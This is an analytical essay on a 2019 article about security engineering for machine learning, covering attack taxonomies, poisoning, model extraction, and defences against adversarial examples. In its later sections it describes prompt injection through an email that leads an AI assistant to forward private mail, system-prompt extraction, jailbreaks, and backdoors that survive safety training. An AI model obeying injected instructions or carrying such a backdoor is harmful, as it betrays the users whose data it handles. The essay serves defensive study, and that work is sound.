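# "Security Engineering for Machine Learning" (McGraw, Bonett, Figueroa and Shepardson, 2019)

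## The article and its case for security at the design stage

*Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) is a four-page article by Gary McGraw, Richie Bonett, Harold Figueroa and Victor Shepardson on how to protect machine learning (ML) systems. An ML system includes the trained model and the data, software and processes used to build and run it. The article appeared in "Cybertrust", a column in the IEEE Computer Society's magazine *Computer* (volume 52, number 8, August 2019, pages 54–57). The authors argue that engineers should address security while they are still designing these systems. They describe work in progress and report no experiment.

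All four authors belonged to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Berryville, Virginia. McGraw had founded it with three associates in January 2019, according to The Parallax's interview *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security* (2019). Bonett was also at the College of William & Mary. The byline also lists Figueroa and Shepardson at Ntrepid, a company in Herndon, Virginia. McGraw chaired Ntrepid's technical advisory board from 2016 to 2020, according to his curriculum vitae (McGraw, 2026). Figueroa had a background in applied mathematics and had worked on signal processing and numerical optimization at Cornell, according to his Lawfare profile.

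McGraw was the best known of the four, for his work on software security. He had published on neural networks as early as 1989 and took a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University in 1995. In McGraw and Farrow (2024), *Interview with Gary McGraw*, he recalls that he knew nothing about security when he joined the company Cigital that year to work on a defence-funded project. The project aimed to automatically find buffer overflows, which are mistakes that let input spill past the memory a program has set aside for it. He stayed through Cigital's sale to Synopsys in 2016, wrote several books, including *Building Secure Software* (2001) with John Viega, and retired from Synopsys in January 2019. He then returned to the ML literature to see what had changed in thirty years, and concluded that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security.

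### Models, access, bugs and flaws

Programmers ordinarily write down the steps a program follows, but ML developers supply examples and leave the steps to a learning algorithm. McGraw (2022), in slides also titled *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, uses triangles to explain the difference. A conventional program might look for three intersecting line segments, whereas an ML developer shows a model several triangles and hopes it solves the problem in a reasonable way.

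To train a model, developers typically collect data, convert them into numbers and set part of them aside for testing. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs on the training examples come close to the desired ones. The developers then test the model on the examples they set aside and, if they are satisfied with the results, use it on new inputs. For example, the model might receive a picture of a road sign and output the label "stop". The rule that connects the picture to the label is spread across the parameters rather than written by a person.

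How much of a machine learning system an outsider can inspect varies widely. McGraw and colleagues call a system a white box if its code is fully open and its developers trained it on public data. With a black box, an outsider can only submit inputs and see the outputs, usually through a programming interface on the internet. Many systems fall between the two. A company may train an openly available model on private data, or build a closed product by retraining a public model for a narrower task, a practice called transfer learning. In the second case, an attacker can learn something about the closed product by studying the public model.

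The article also relies on a distinction between bugs and design flaws. A bug is a mistake in the code, such as a call to the C function *gets()*, which reads input without checking that it fits in the memory set aside for it. A flaw is a weakness in the system's design, such as a plan that lets an attacker sit unnoticed between two parties and alter their messages. In *How to Avoid the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, McGraw says that security defects are split evenly between the two kinds, though they form a continuum. Automated tools can catch many bugs by scanning code, but McGraw writes that "you can't find design defects by staring at code" in *Architectural Risk Analysis* (2006), a chapter of the book that the 2019 article cites for its method.

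### From "penetrate and patch" to design review

Software companies were slow to start looking for flaws. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1997) described the usual commercial practice at the time. After release, a "tiger team" of friendly attackers broke into the system, and someone then patched the hole they had used. McGraw called this "penetrate and patch" and wanted to scrap it. A patch closes one hole but doesn't change the way of working that produced it, so the next release will have others.

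In an essay also titled *Building Secure Software*, McGraw (2002) cited figures from the engineering company TRW, which had reported that each defect cost over $10,000 to fix during testing or maintenance, but under $1,500 during requirements, design or coding. McGraw calls this difference an order of magnitude, though the figures show only that the later fixes cost more than about 6.7 times as much. McGraw also noted that reported software vulnerabilities had risen from fewer than 500 a year before 1999 to almost 2,500 in 2001. McGraw's remedy was to build software that withstands attack, mostly by "getting the design right (hard) and avoiding common mistakes (easy)".

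The essay ran opposite a reply from Greg Hoglund, who later wrote two books with McGraw. Hoglund agreed that developers should fix the underlying problems in their software, but doubted that they ever fully could, because nobody can reproduce the complexity of the real world in a laboratory. He also defended the "band-aid" tools that filter a program's input, arguing that they give developers time to make proper repairs.

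Security practitioners ended up using a mix of methods. In the abstract of his talk *No Security Meter for AI*, McGraw (2026) traces a thirty-year path from black-box penetration testing, through code analysis and then architectural analysis, to standards for how an organisation runs its whole development process. Architectural risk analysis is the stage relevant to the 2019 article. Reviewers take a high-level picture of a system, examine its components and the flows between them, and identify and rank the risks that come from the design. The article notes that some people call the result a threat model.

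### The argument of 2019

"Security Engineering for Machine Learning" opens with the claim that the use of ML was "exploding", partly because of hype, although users often understood it poorly. McGraw and his co-authors attribute much of the recent progress to faster processors and larger data sets, and describe deep learning as sophisticated associative learning that rests on algorithms from the past thirty years. A reader can reject this deflationary history and still accept the premise that people were adopting ML hastily and with poor understanding. The article cites no survey to show either the haste or the poor understanding. The premise rests on McGraw's experience. He told The Parallax that people were building these systems without really thinking about security, and that it reminded him of software in the early 1990s.

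The authors say that most earlier work dealt with particular attacks on running ML systems or with operational security, which means protecting an existing system and keeping its data intact. They liken the attack research, reasonably enough, to dynamic analysis, in which a tester runs a program to see how it misbehaves. In the interview, McGraw gives the example of a researcher who put tape on a stop sign so that an autonomous vehicle's model took it for a 45 mph speed limit. The taped sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The experiment shows that this model fails on this input, but not which earlier decision the engineers should have made differently, whether about the training data, the model or the vehicle's reliance on a single camera image.

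The authors still support research on adversarial examples, writing, "Just for the record, we encourage these lines of inquiry." The rest of the article is consistent with this, since BIML's first project was a catalogue of known attacks, which the authors wanted so that designers could weigh their choices against evidence of how attackers treat real systems.

The argument also depends on a claim that the article leaves largely implicit, that neither kind of earlier work shows an engineer how to build a secure system. McGraw is more explicit about the attack papers in the interview, where he calls them important but says that they do not get to "the design aspect", meaning how to fix these systems or whether anyone can. This generalisation goes too far, because adversarial training came out of attack research and changes how developers build a model, by adding adversarial examples to the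 training data. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, reports that careful adversarial training can outperform many defences that are more elaborate against small alterations of the input.

A weaker version of the step has better support. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a review, with full access, of deployed ML systems with millions of users. They concluded that such algorithmic defences had not substantially improved security in practice, because they assume an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image's pixels. Most real attackers either cannot make such changes or have no reason to limit themselves to them.

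If the premises hold, someone has to analyse the design itself. For McGraw and colleagues, this means finding out how engineers put ML systems together, making explicit the tradeoffs they accepted, and asking what happens when an ML system becomes part of a larger system.

### The complaint about Papernot

McGraw and colleagues single out a paper by Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, as an example of the operational approach. Papernot had presented it as a keynote at a workshop on AI and security in October 2018. He goes through ten principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s and asks what each would mean for ML. McGraw and colleagues describe this as "an operational perspective" and say that it does not go far enough into ML design to satisfy their goals. In their later report, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning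 Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) call Papernot's paper seminal but still say that it "only begins to scratch the surface of ML security design".

Much of what Papernot proposes concerns design, so "operational" describes it poorly. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, he considers a system that keeps learning after release. For each new batch of data, it would train a candidate model, compare it with the current model on held-back data, and discard both the candidate and the batch if performance shifted too much. An attacker would then have to corrupt the system gradually and with more effort. Under separation of privilege, he points to federated learning, in which users' own devices compute updates to a shared model so that nobody has to gather the raw data in one place. Under least privilege, he suggests that a system might lose access to its training data once training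 is over. An engineer would have to settle all of this before building anything. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017), which applied the same principles to ML earlier, also describes them as principles "for the construction of secure systems". Some of Papernot's proposals are operational, chiefly those for logging and auditing the queries that a model receives.

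The criticism that Papernot does not go far enough is fairer. He arranges his material by principle, so it does not list the parts of an ML system and what can go wrong in each. He says he does not attempt a comprehensive review. He also leaves unsolved the problem of how to state a security policy for an ML system precisely, and most of his programme depends on solving it. Without such a policy, nobody can verify that a trained model meets its requirements or decide on principle which outputs the system should withhold.

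But the 2019 article does not solve that problem either, and in four pages it goes no deeper into the design of ML systems than Papernot had. The complaint McGraw and his coauthors make is best read as describing the work they intended to do.

### How far the comparison with software carries

The missing policy is awkward for BIML's argument, which rests on an analogy with software. Someone who reviews ordinary software can check the design against a specification and, if need be, read the source code. A trained model has neither in the usual sense, because its behaviour comes from parameters that nobody wrote and developers often turn to ML precisely because they cannot specify the task. Papernot gives the example of a common measure of how thoroughly a tool has checked a program, the number of lines it has executed. In most ML software a single prediction runs practically every line, because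 the work consists of matrix arithmetic, so the measure reaches its maximum at once without showing what the model has learned. McGraw's own triangle example is only partly specified, because the developer has said what to recognise but not how.

The article does not address this objection, but a point McGraw makes in an interview with The Parallax could serve as a reply. People treat ML algorithms as a black box, he says, "but they're not a black box. They're software." People did design the parts around the model, which include the sensors or interfaces that supply raw input, the preprocessing, the division of the data into training and validation sets, the training itself, evaluation and production. A reviewer can go through these parts in order and ask where an attacker could get in and what the engineers assumed at each point. McGraw gives the example of a bank that trains a model on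 personal financial data to help decide who gets a loan. Without interpreting any of the model's parameters, the reviewer can see that confidential records go into the system, that outsiders can query the model, and that somebody might infer the records from its outputs.

McGraw later gave another reason to start with the design. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, he estimates that the data sets used to train, test and operate an ML system account for 60% or more of its security risk, and that source code accounts for part of the rest. He does not derive the figure, so it should count as an expert's guess. If it is even roughly right, the lack of readable code matters less than the analogy suggests, and reviewers should spend most of their time on where the data come from and who can change them.

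Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, provide independent evidence for the reply. In the systems they examined, vulnerabilities often arose from the conventional program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models kept processing data outside the range they could handle, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed the problem. This is a classic design flaw, and testing one model in isolation would miss it. However, Evtimov and colleagues found such flaws while developing attacks, which makes attack research and design analysis seem less distinct than the 2019 article suggests.

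They also found that some ordinary security practices transferred badly. Checking for invalid input is routine in software, but with a statistical model the defender often cannot tell whether a strange input is an attack or a genuine case missing from the training data. So McGraw's reply works better for the system than for the model at its centre. Reviewers can establish that an attacker could reach the training data, but not what the trained model will do with every picture someone might show it. Hoglund's old point about the limits of the laboratory applies more strongly here than it did to the software of 2002, and the authors have good reason to keep encouraging the people who attack running systems.

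When they wrote the article, McGraw and colleagues were building a taxonomy that sorts known attacks on ML into six categories, exploring a hypothesis that links the security of ML systems to how they represent data, and preparing an architectural risk analysis of ML systems in general.

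## Six kinds of attack on a machine learning system

McGraw and colleagues classify attacks on ML systems by what the attacker does and which part of the system the attacker targets. A manipulation attack changes how the system behaves, while an extraction attack draws secret information out of it. Either kind can target the input, the training data or the model, which makes six categories. BIML first published the taxonomy in May 2019. It covers only attacks on ML algorithms, not attacks on the software frameworks and hardware that run them.

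### The six categories

In input manipulation, the attacker gives a running system an input that reliably produces an output its creators did not intend. This includes adversarial examples such as the taped stop sign. The article's other examples are spam that gets past a filter and broken language processing.

In training-data manipulation, better known as data poisoning, the attacker changes the data that a model learns from in order to impair or steer its later behaviour. For instance, an attacker might publish bogus data to interfere with medical diagnoses or financial forecasts. The article also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from raw Twitter posts. Microsoft shut it down after internet trolls got it to produce bigoted messages.

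"Security Engineering for Machine Learning" reported finding few published examples of model manipulation, so it described a hypothetical one. An attacker publishes an open model with hidden behaviour, other developers adopt the model without knowing about that behaviour, and the attacker later exploits it. The paper said the category deserved attention because transfer learning was spreading and ML developers commonly release code, and even model parameters, under permissive licences.

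Input extraction applies where outputs are public but inputs should stay secret. The attacker works backwards from the outputs to the inputs, for example from a model's recommended drug dosage to features of the patient's medical record. The article cites research in which attackers produced a recognisable picture of a face from a face-recognition model's label and confidence score, which estimates how likely the label is to be correct.

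In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers details of the data a model learned from. The article describes no particular case but cites work on membership inference, which is finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that this alone can do harm. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone took part may reveal their diagnosis. They also describe a simple method. Training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the training examples, so the attacker measures the loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

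Model extraction means copying the behaviour or parameters of any system that isn't fully white box. The attacker may want to steal a proprietary model, or to study the copy in order to mount white-box attacks on a system that its owners meant to be a black box. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that exact extraction is impossible, but attackers can aim for a different model that performs about as well on the same task. Even so, researchers have recovered one layer of parameters, up to symmetries, from commercial language models that they could only query.

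### A loan model under attack

All six attacks are possible in principle against a loan model like the one in McGraw's example of the bank.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input (a loan application) | An applicant rewords a job title and splits one debt into two until the model approves a loan it should refuse. | Someone learns what interest rate the bank offered a neighbour and works back to the neighbour's income. |
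| Training data (past borrowers' records) | A fraud ring repays many small loans from one postcode, so that the next version of the model treats the postcode as a sign of reliability. | An outsider tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. |
| Model | The bank adapts a published model whose author arranged for it to approve anyone with a certain employer. | A competitor submits thousands of applications and trains a copy on the answers. |

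Under the article's definition, an attack counts as input manipulation, the first category, only if it produces an output that the system's creators did not intend. An applicant who lies to a bank about their income does not meet this definition, because they get the decision that the bank intended for someone with that income. The model has worked correctly, and the bank needs to check payslips.

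Attackers can also combine categories. A fraud ring with a copy of the model can try out applications in private and send the bank only the one that works.

McGraw and his colleagues wanted the taxonomy to inform design tradeoffs, and the bank faces one when it decides how much to tell applicants. If it shows a score alongside each decision, rejected applicants can see which changes help, but a competitor also learns more from every query. Their 2020 report makes the same point, that confidence scores help an attacker adjust an input but a system that withholds them is much harder to use correctly. A designer going through the six categories would notice that this choice affects input manipulation and all three kinds of extraction.

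A designer would not learn from the article how likely each attack is. The authors promise "real-world data about how fielded systems are attacked", but most of their examples come from research papers, and Tay is the only incident they name. When they call input manipulation by far the most common kind of attack, they mean in the literature. A bank with a limited budget would need other evidence to decide whether to worry more about doctored applications or leaked records.

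### The 2020 revision

In the 2020 report, McGraw and his co-authors kept the six categories but made the definitions more precise. They describe manipulation as an attack on the integrity of a system's operation, and extraction as an attack on confidentiality. They also add the names "backdooring" and "supply chain" attack for model manipulation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger at will.

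A chatbot that keeps learning, as Tay did, may treat the same message as both an input and training data, so the 2019 definitions don't settle which category an abusive message belongs to. The 2020 report classifies such attacks by their effect. Input manipulation changes how the system responds to the malicious input itself, whereas data manipulation changes how it responds to future inputs. A troll who provokes one offensive reply has manipulated an input, but if the chatbot is offensive to everyone the next day as a result, the troll has manipulated its training data. The distinction matters because restoring an earlier version of the model would undo the second attack but leave the system open to the first.

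McGraw and colleagues then compared their taxonomy with *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft that NIST had released for comment in October 2019. The draft classified attacks by target, technique and how much the attacker knows. It treated defences and consequences as separate dimensions because an attack's consequences also depend on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted. McGraw and colleagues called the draft a helpful guide to the literature but considered their own scheme simpler and better suited to people trying to secure a system.

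They also said that their distinction between manipulation and extraction "maps effectively" to the consequences in the NIST draft by Tabassi and colleagues. This is only partly true, because the draft lists violations of integrity, availability and confidentiality, and BIML's scheme has no counterpart for availability.

The revision did not clear up the meaning of "model inversion". In 2019 McGraw and colleagues gave it as another name for both input extraction and training-data extraction. In 2020 they made "inference attacks" the main name for training-data extraction but still listed "model inversion" under both. The face example may also be in the wrong category. In that attack, the attacker starts from a person's name and searches for the picture that the model most confidently matches to it. The picture reflects what the model learned about that person in training and is not a photograph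 that anyone submitted, so it seems at least as natural to call the attack training-data extraction. Tabassi and colleagues are also inconsistent, describing inversion in one passage as reconstructing training data and in another as filling in the missing parts of partly known inputs. A designer needs to know which is meant, because hiding outputs from outsiders protects a user's input but does nothing about what the model has memorised.

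### Attacks on availability

Availability, the third of the traditional goals of computer security, means that a system keeps working for the people entitled to use it. It had a place in ML security well before 2019. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classified attacks along three dimensions:

- **Influence:** whether the attacker alters the training data (a causative attack) or only exploits the trained model's mistakes (exploratory).
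- **Security violation:** whether harmful items get through (integrity) or the system denies service, usually by blocking harmless ones (availability).
- **Specificity:** whether the attacker cares about a particular item (targeted) or a broad class of them (indiscriminate).

This makes eight classes, which Barreno and his co-authors illustrated with attacks on a spam filter. In a causative attack on integrity, a spammer planning to send an advertisement for watches first sends innocent messages that contain the same words in a different order. A filter that counts single words treats the two alike, so after training on the innocent messages it lets the advertisement through. In a causative attack on availability, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and a filter trained on this spam starts to block legitimate mail.

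*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an extreme version of the second attack against a real spam filter, SpamBayes. The attack messages contained a very large vocabulary, up to an entire dictionary, and were highly effective even as a small percentage of the training set. A user whose legitimate mail keeps disappearing is likely to switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

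BIML's taxonomy classes both attacks as training-data manipulation, which describes how they work but doesn't distinguish the harm they do. Under the 2020 definitions, both are attacks on integrity, although one lets spam in and the other blocks legitimate mail. A bank would care about the equivalent difference between a model that approves bad loans and one that rejects every applicant.

Some attacks on availability fit none of the six categories. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time or power. Vassilev and colleagues say this requires only the ability to query the model. The model's answers may all be correct, so the attack isn't input manipulation as the article defines it, and it reveals no secrets. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues listed denial of service as a risk to the system as a whole, outside the taxonomy of attacks.

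Barreno's third dimension, specificity, is also missing from BIML's scheme, and it affects how easily a defender can spot an attack. If the bank tests each new version of its loan model on applications it has held back, it will probably notice poisoning that makes its decisions worse overall, but it could easily miss poisoning that helps a single applicant.

In other respects BIML's scheme is more complete. Barreno and colleagues had no class for stolen secrets. Huang and colleagues, who included three of the same researchers, acknowledged the omission and added privacy as a third kind of security violation. The influence dimension also separates attackers only by whether they control training data, so an attacker who tampers directly with a finished model has no obvious place. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021)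 say the three dimensions apply to supervised learning in general, in which a model learns from labelled examples. But they still describe an availability violation as an overload of false positives, which makes sense for a filter but much less for a translation system.

### NIST's 2025 taxonomy and prompt injection

NIST withdrew its 2019 draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new series, which includes the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. McGraw and his co-authors also discussed the attacker's knowledge, from white box to black box, but left it out of the six categories.

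The NIST report covers attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI it adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what a system may produce. BIML would classify a jailbreak, a prompt written for this purpose, as input manipulation, since the output is not what the creators intended. Treating misuse as a separate goal makes it clearer that the harm falls on people other than the user, who is usually the attacker and gets the output they asked for.

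The NIST report also separates capabilities that BIML leaves out or merges. One is control of source code, which lets an attacker alter a third-party library or the random number generator used in training. This detail makes the report more than a hundred pages long, and the same technique appears under several goals. A design team could go through BIML's six categories in one meeting.

BIML also includes input extraction, which NIST's scheme omits for predictive systems such as the bank's loan model. For those systems, Vassilev and colleagues describe privacy attacks only on the training data and the model. They do cover secret inputs to generative AI. Developers often put confidential instructions before the user's text, and other researchers used a small set of fixed queries to recover more than 60% of such prompts for certain combinations of model and data set. Others reconstructed the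 prompts behind AI-generated images from the images themselves. Both attacks largely fit the 2019 article's definition of input extraction.

Prompt injection is a harder case. Large language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in text that the developer meant the model to treat as data. For example, an attacker might email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their mail, causing the assistant to forward private messages to the attacker.

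The attacker altered an input, so this is input manipulation, but the purpose was to extract secrets. One could record it as two attacks in a row, as when a fraud ring copies the loan model and then exploits it. That works if the private messages were part of the model's input. But if the assistant had to fetch them from a mailbox, the secret was not in the input, the training data or the model, and none of the three extraction categories applies. BIML's scheme is adequate only if everything worth stealing is inside the ML system. That was a reasonable assumption in 2019, but it fails once developers connect models to mailboxes and databases.

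NIST lists this kind of injection under three goals. Besides stealing data, an attacker can make a model give false summaries, which violates integrity, or tell it to carry out a long task before every answer, which violates availability. Grouping attacks by goal helps someone work out what could go wrong. BIML's single category is more useful to an engineer who wants to know where the danger enters, because all three attacks enter through text from an untrusted source.

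Prompt injection also supports the article's larger argument about design. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects data. They write that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection, and suggest that developers design applications assuming it will happen, for example by using several models with different permissions. In the article's terms, mixing instructions with data is a design flaw, and patching individual prompts won't remove it.

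### Model manipulation since 2019

Researchers have since done much of the work on model manipulation that the article found missing. By 2025, according to Vassilev and colleagues, developers of generative AI commonly built on models from third parties, which gives attackers the opening that the article described. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in such a model can persist after its adopters retrain it for their own purposes, and even after additional safety training. So the bank in the earlier example could not rely on its own training to remove the hidden rule about employers.

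The NIST report calls this kind of attack model poisoning and says it is most prevalent in the supply chain and in federated learning, where a participant can send the shared model a malicious update. This does not establish how often such attacks succeed against systems in use, and the persistent backdoors were research demonstrations.

Vassilev and his co-authors also describe a form of model manipulation that the 2019 article does not cover. People who can change a model's parameters, because its developer has published them or sells access to further training, can remove its safety restrictions. These people alter the model for their own use, so checking where a downloaded model came from would not help. That check still matters for a company such as the bank, but the usual scans for software vulnerabilities can miss a backdoor in a model's parameters. The report recommends treating models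 as untrusted components and limiting the damage their outputs can do.

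## The hypothesis that better representation makes systems safer

A representation is the form in which an ML system encodes data at the input, inside the model or at the output. McGraw and colleagues offer the working hypothesis that better ways of representing data "can lead directly to more secure ML systems", because attackers can easily tamper with unstable representations, often without anyone noticing.

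The examples that developers set aside for testing come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. A good score on them shows that the model has not just memorised its training examples, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other kinds of input. In the bank example, past loan applications show how the model treats ordinary borrowers, but not how it treats an application written to mislead it. Input manipulation uses inputs like this, for which nobody knows how the system will behave, and data poisoning changes the training distribution itself. McGraw et al. conclude that engineers must understand a system's representations over every input it could receive.

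The point about testing is hard to dispute, but the conclusion requires a great deal. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. Since nobody can test them all, an engineer would need some mathematical property of the representation that holds for every one.

The authors also worry that an "overfocus on pure learning strategies without regard to representational fluidity" may be adding risk by accident. They don't define "representational fluidity", but in the 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues say that a model builds up a somewhat fluid representation when it generalises well from examples. They seem to object that developers let the learning algorithm find its own encoding and accept whatever gives a good test score. An engineer who considered the encoding first might choose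 one that is harder to disturb.

### Two ideas from numerical computing and statistics

"Security Engineering for Machine Learning" says that other fields discovered the basic principles long ago, and it names several concepts without giving formulas. Two small examples illustrate these concepts.

The first concept is ill-conditioning. Suppose a camera's blur multiplies the data by 1 in one direction and by 0.01 in a second, independent direction. These multipliers are the blur's singular values, and the largest divided by the smallest is its condition number, 100. If the true signal is 3 in the strong direction and 2 in the weak one, the blurred signal is 3 and 0.02. Noise of 0.05 in the weak direction raises the 0.02 to 0.07. Software that undoes the blur divides by 0.01 and gets 7 instead of 2, so noise of 0.05 becomes an error of 5. Dropping the weak direction gives 0, an error of 2.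 Damping it, for instance by dividing by 0.1 instead of 0.01, gives 0.7, an error of 1.3.

"Security Engineering for Machine Learning" uses image deblurring to make this point, and says ML systems should likewise weaken or discard information from directions with small singular values. Doing so loses some real information, since the weak direction held a real signal of 2, so it helps only when the noise in that direction outweighs the information.

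Leverage, the second concept, measures how strongly a data point pulls a fitted line towards itself. For a line fitted to n points, the leverage of a point is h = 1/n + (x − mean)²/Σ(x − mean)². Take five points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. Their mean is 6 and their squared distances from it total 250, so the last point has h = 1/5 + 196/250 = 0.984. No other point has a leverage above 0.3. If every y equals its x, the line has a slope of 1. If an attacker changes the last y from 20 to 0, the slope becomes −0.12, although y still rises with x across the other four points. The formula uses only the x values, so a defender can flag the point without knowing whether its y is false.

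Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) have since applied condition numbers to neural networks in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*. They use the product of the condition numbers of a network's layers and activation functions to bound how strongly it reacts to small input changes. When they trained a compressed image classifier with a penalty on high condition numbers, its accuracy under attack rose from 72.41% to 78.68%, with no loss on unaltered images. The attack took a single step, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness against more persistent attackers.

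However, the advice to discard small singular values does not carry over directly, because a network layer amplifies the strong directions, not the weak ones that undoing a blur amplifies. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, show that when a few strong directions dominate a layer, an attacker can make a small change along them that the layer magnifies. Discarding the weak directions would not fix this.

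### Two proposed defences and a "wild speculation"

The article proposes two uses for these ideas. The first is anomaly detection, scoring how typical each input is. During training, the scores could expose unusual, high-leverage examples that might poison the model. During operation, they would show how each new input compares with the training data. The article describes this as a "model-independent" way to judge whether the system is likely to perform as expected, because it shows whether the system is interpolating between familiar cases or extrapolating beyond them.

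The second proposal is to transform inputs before the model receives them. Raw input contains much variation irrelevant to the task, and a model is likely to learn some of it. The bad information then becomes "entangled with the good", as the authors put it, and an attacker can use low-level noise to make the model classify a turtle as a rifle. A transformation that removed the irrelevant variation would also remove the attacker's means of doing this.

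The authors add, under the heading "Wild speculation", that animals' senses already discard information in this way. Humans hear only some frequencies and see only some wavelengths, and other species have different limits that suit their own opportunities and risks. The authors think evolution built much of this filtering into the body, and that not all of it comes from Hebbian learning, in which connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. They recommend experimenting with various learning algorithms.

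Limiting wavelengths would not help against an attacker who alters a photograph, because the changes are in visible light. Limiting fine detail might be more relevant. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss patterns that models use because human perception is less acute, or because people cannot grasp patterns spread across a whole image. But it also describes experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels for adversarial images at rates well above chance, so human vision does not filter out all of these patterns.

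### Attackers who know the transformation

Researchers had tested input transformations before the article appeared, but it cites none of their experiments. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading ML conference that year. One of those papers had proposed five transformations, including JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% on a large collection of photographs. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0%, using the smallest alterations the original study had considered.

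The transformations made attacks harder to compute without removing the underlying weakness. Attackers usually rely on the gradient, which measures how small changes to an input affect the model's error. These defences hid the gradient by adding steps that were random or had no usable gradient. But a transformed picture still closely resembles the original, so an attacker can estimate the gradient well enough to attack the model.

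Another of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, changed the representation. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, no better than an ordinary model. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, and adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30%. This counts against the complaint about overfocus, since the defence that worked best was a learning strategy.

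A third defence, PixelDefend, combined both of the article's proposals by replacing each input with a more typical picture close to it. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 46% to 9%. Against a similar defence, Athalye and colleagues found pictures that the model misclassified even though they already counted as typical, so even a perfect version of the transformation would have left them unchanged. Athalye and colleagues also examined a detector that measured how far an input lay from its neighbours. It missed adversarial examples that the model classified with high confidence, even when the attacker had not tried to evade it.

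More recent defences use powerful image generators to "purify" inputs, with similar results. *FlowPure* (2025) introduces one such purifier and reports that it and all the others tested failed against attackers who had full access and adapted to the defence. Adversarial training did better, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks developed against one purifier also work against others with quite different designs, so keeping the choice of purifier secret offers limited protection.

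*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports results for transformations that take little compute and protect AI agents reading web shop pages. Against attackers who did not know the defence, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% and added noise kept it at 39.6%. When the attackers knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively on a sample of 60 pages. The transformations lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by only about three percentage points, so they may be worth using against a careless attacker.

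"Security Engineering for Machine Learning" claimed only that transformations can defend against "some kinds of ML attacks", and that remains true. But security engineers consider a design weak if it is safe only while nobody knows how it works. McGraw and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an attacker who knows how a system filters raw data may be able to use that knowledge against it.

### Filtering the training data

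Anomaly detection has a similar weakness. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove unusual training examples. One measured the distance from each example to the centre of its class, and another the distance to its nearest neighbours. A third used the mathematics the article borrows. It removed examples that were far from a few strong directions, on the assumption that clean data lie mostly along them.

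Each of the five filters discarded the most unusual 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. Attacks designed to get past all five filters raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%, and that of a model judging film reviews from 12% to 29%. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. Older attacks that ignored the filters all failed, so filtering does stop an attacker who does not expect it.

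As part of their method, Koh and colleagues placed poisoned examples close together so that each made the others look normal. The leverage example shows why this works. If a second point is added at x = 20, each has a leverage of 0.496, down from 0.984 for the single point, but together they pull the line at least as hard as it did. Koh and colleagues also found that regularisation, which the article lists among the established remedies, can make poisoning worse. It limits the influence of any single example, but it also makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned ones.

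Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, provide the best early evidence for the hypothesis. They added pictures with a small mark and a false label to CIFAR-10, so that the trained model would give that label to any picture with the mark. To find the poisoned pictures, they took these steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including the poisoned pictures.
2. For each label, collect the network's internal representation of every picture.
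3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, and score each picture by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
4. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network.

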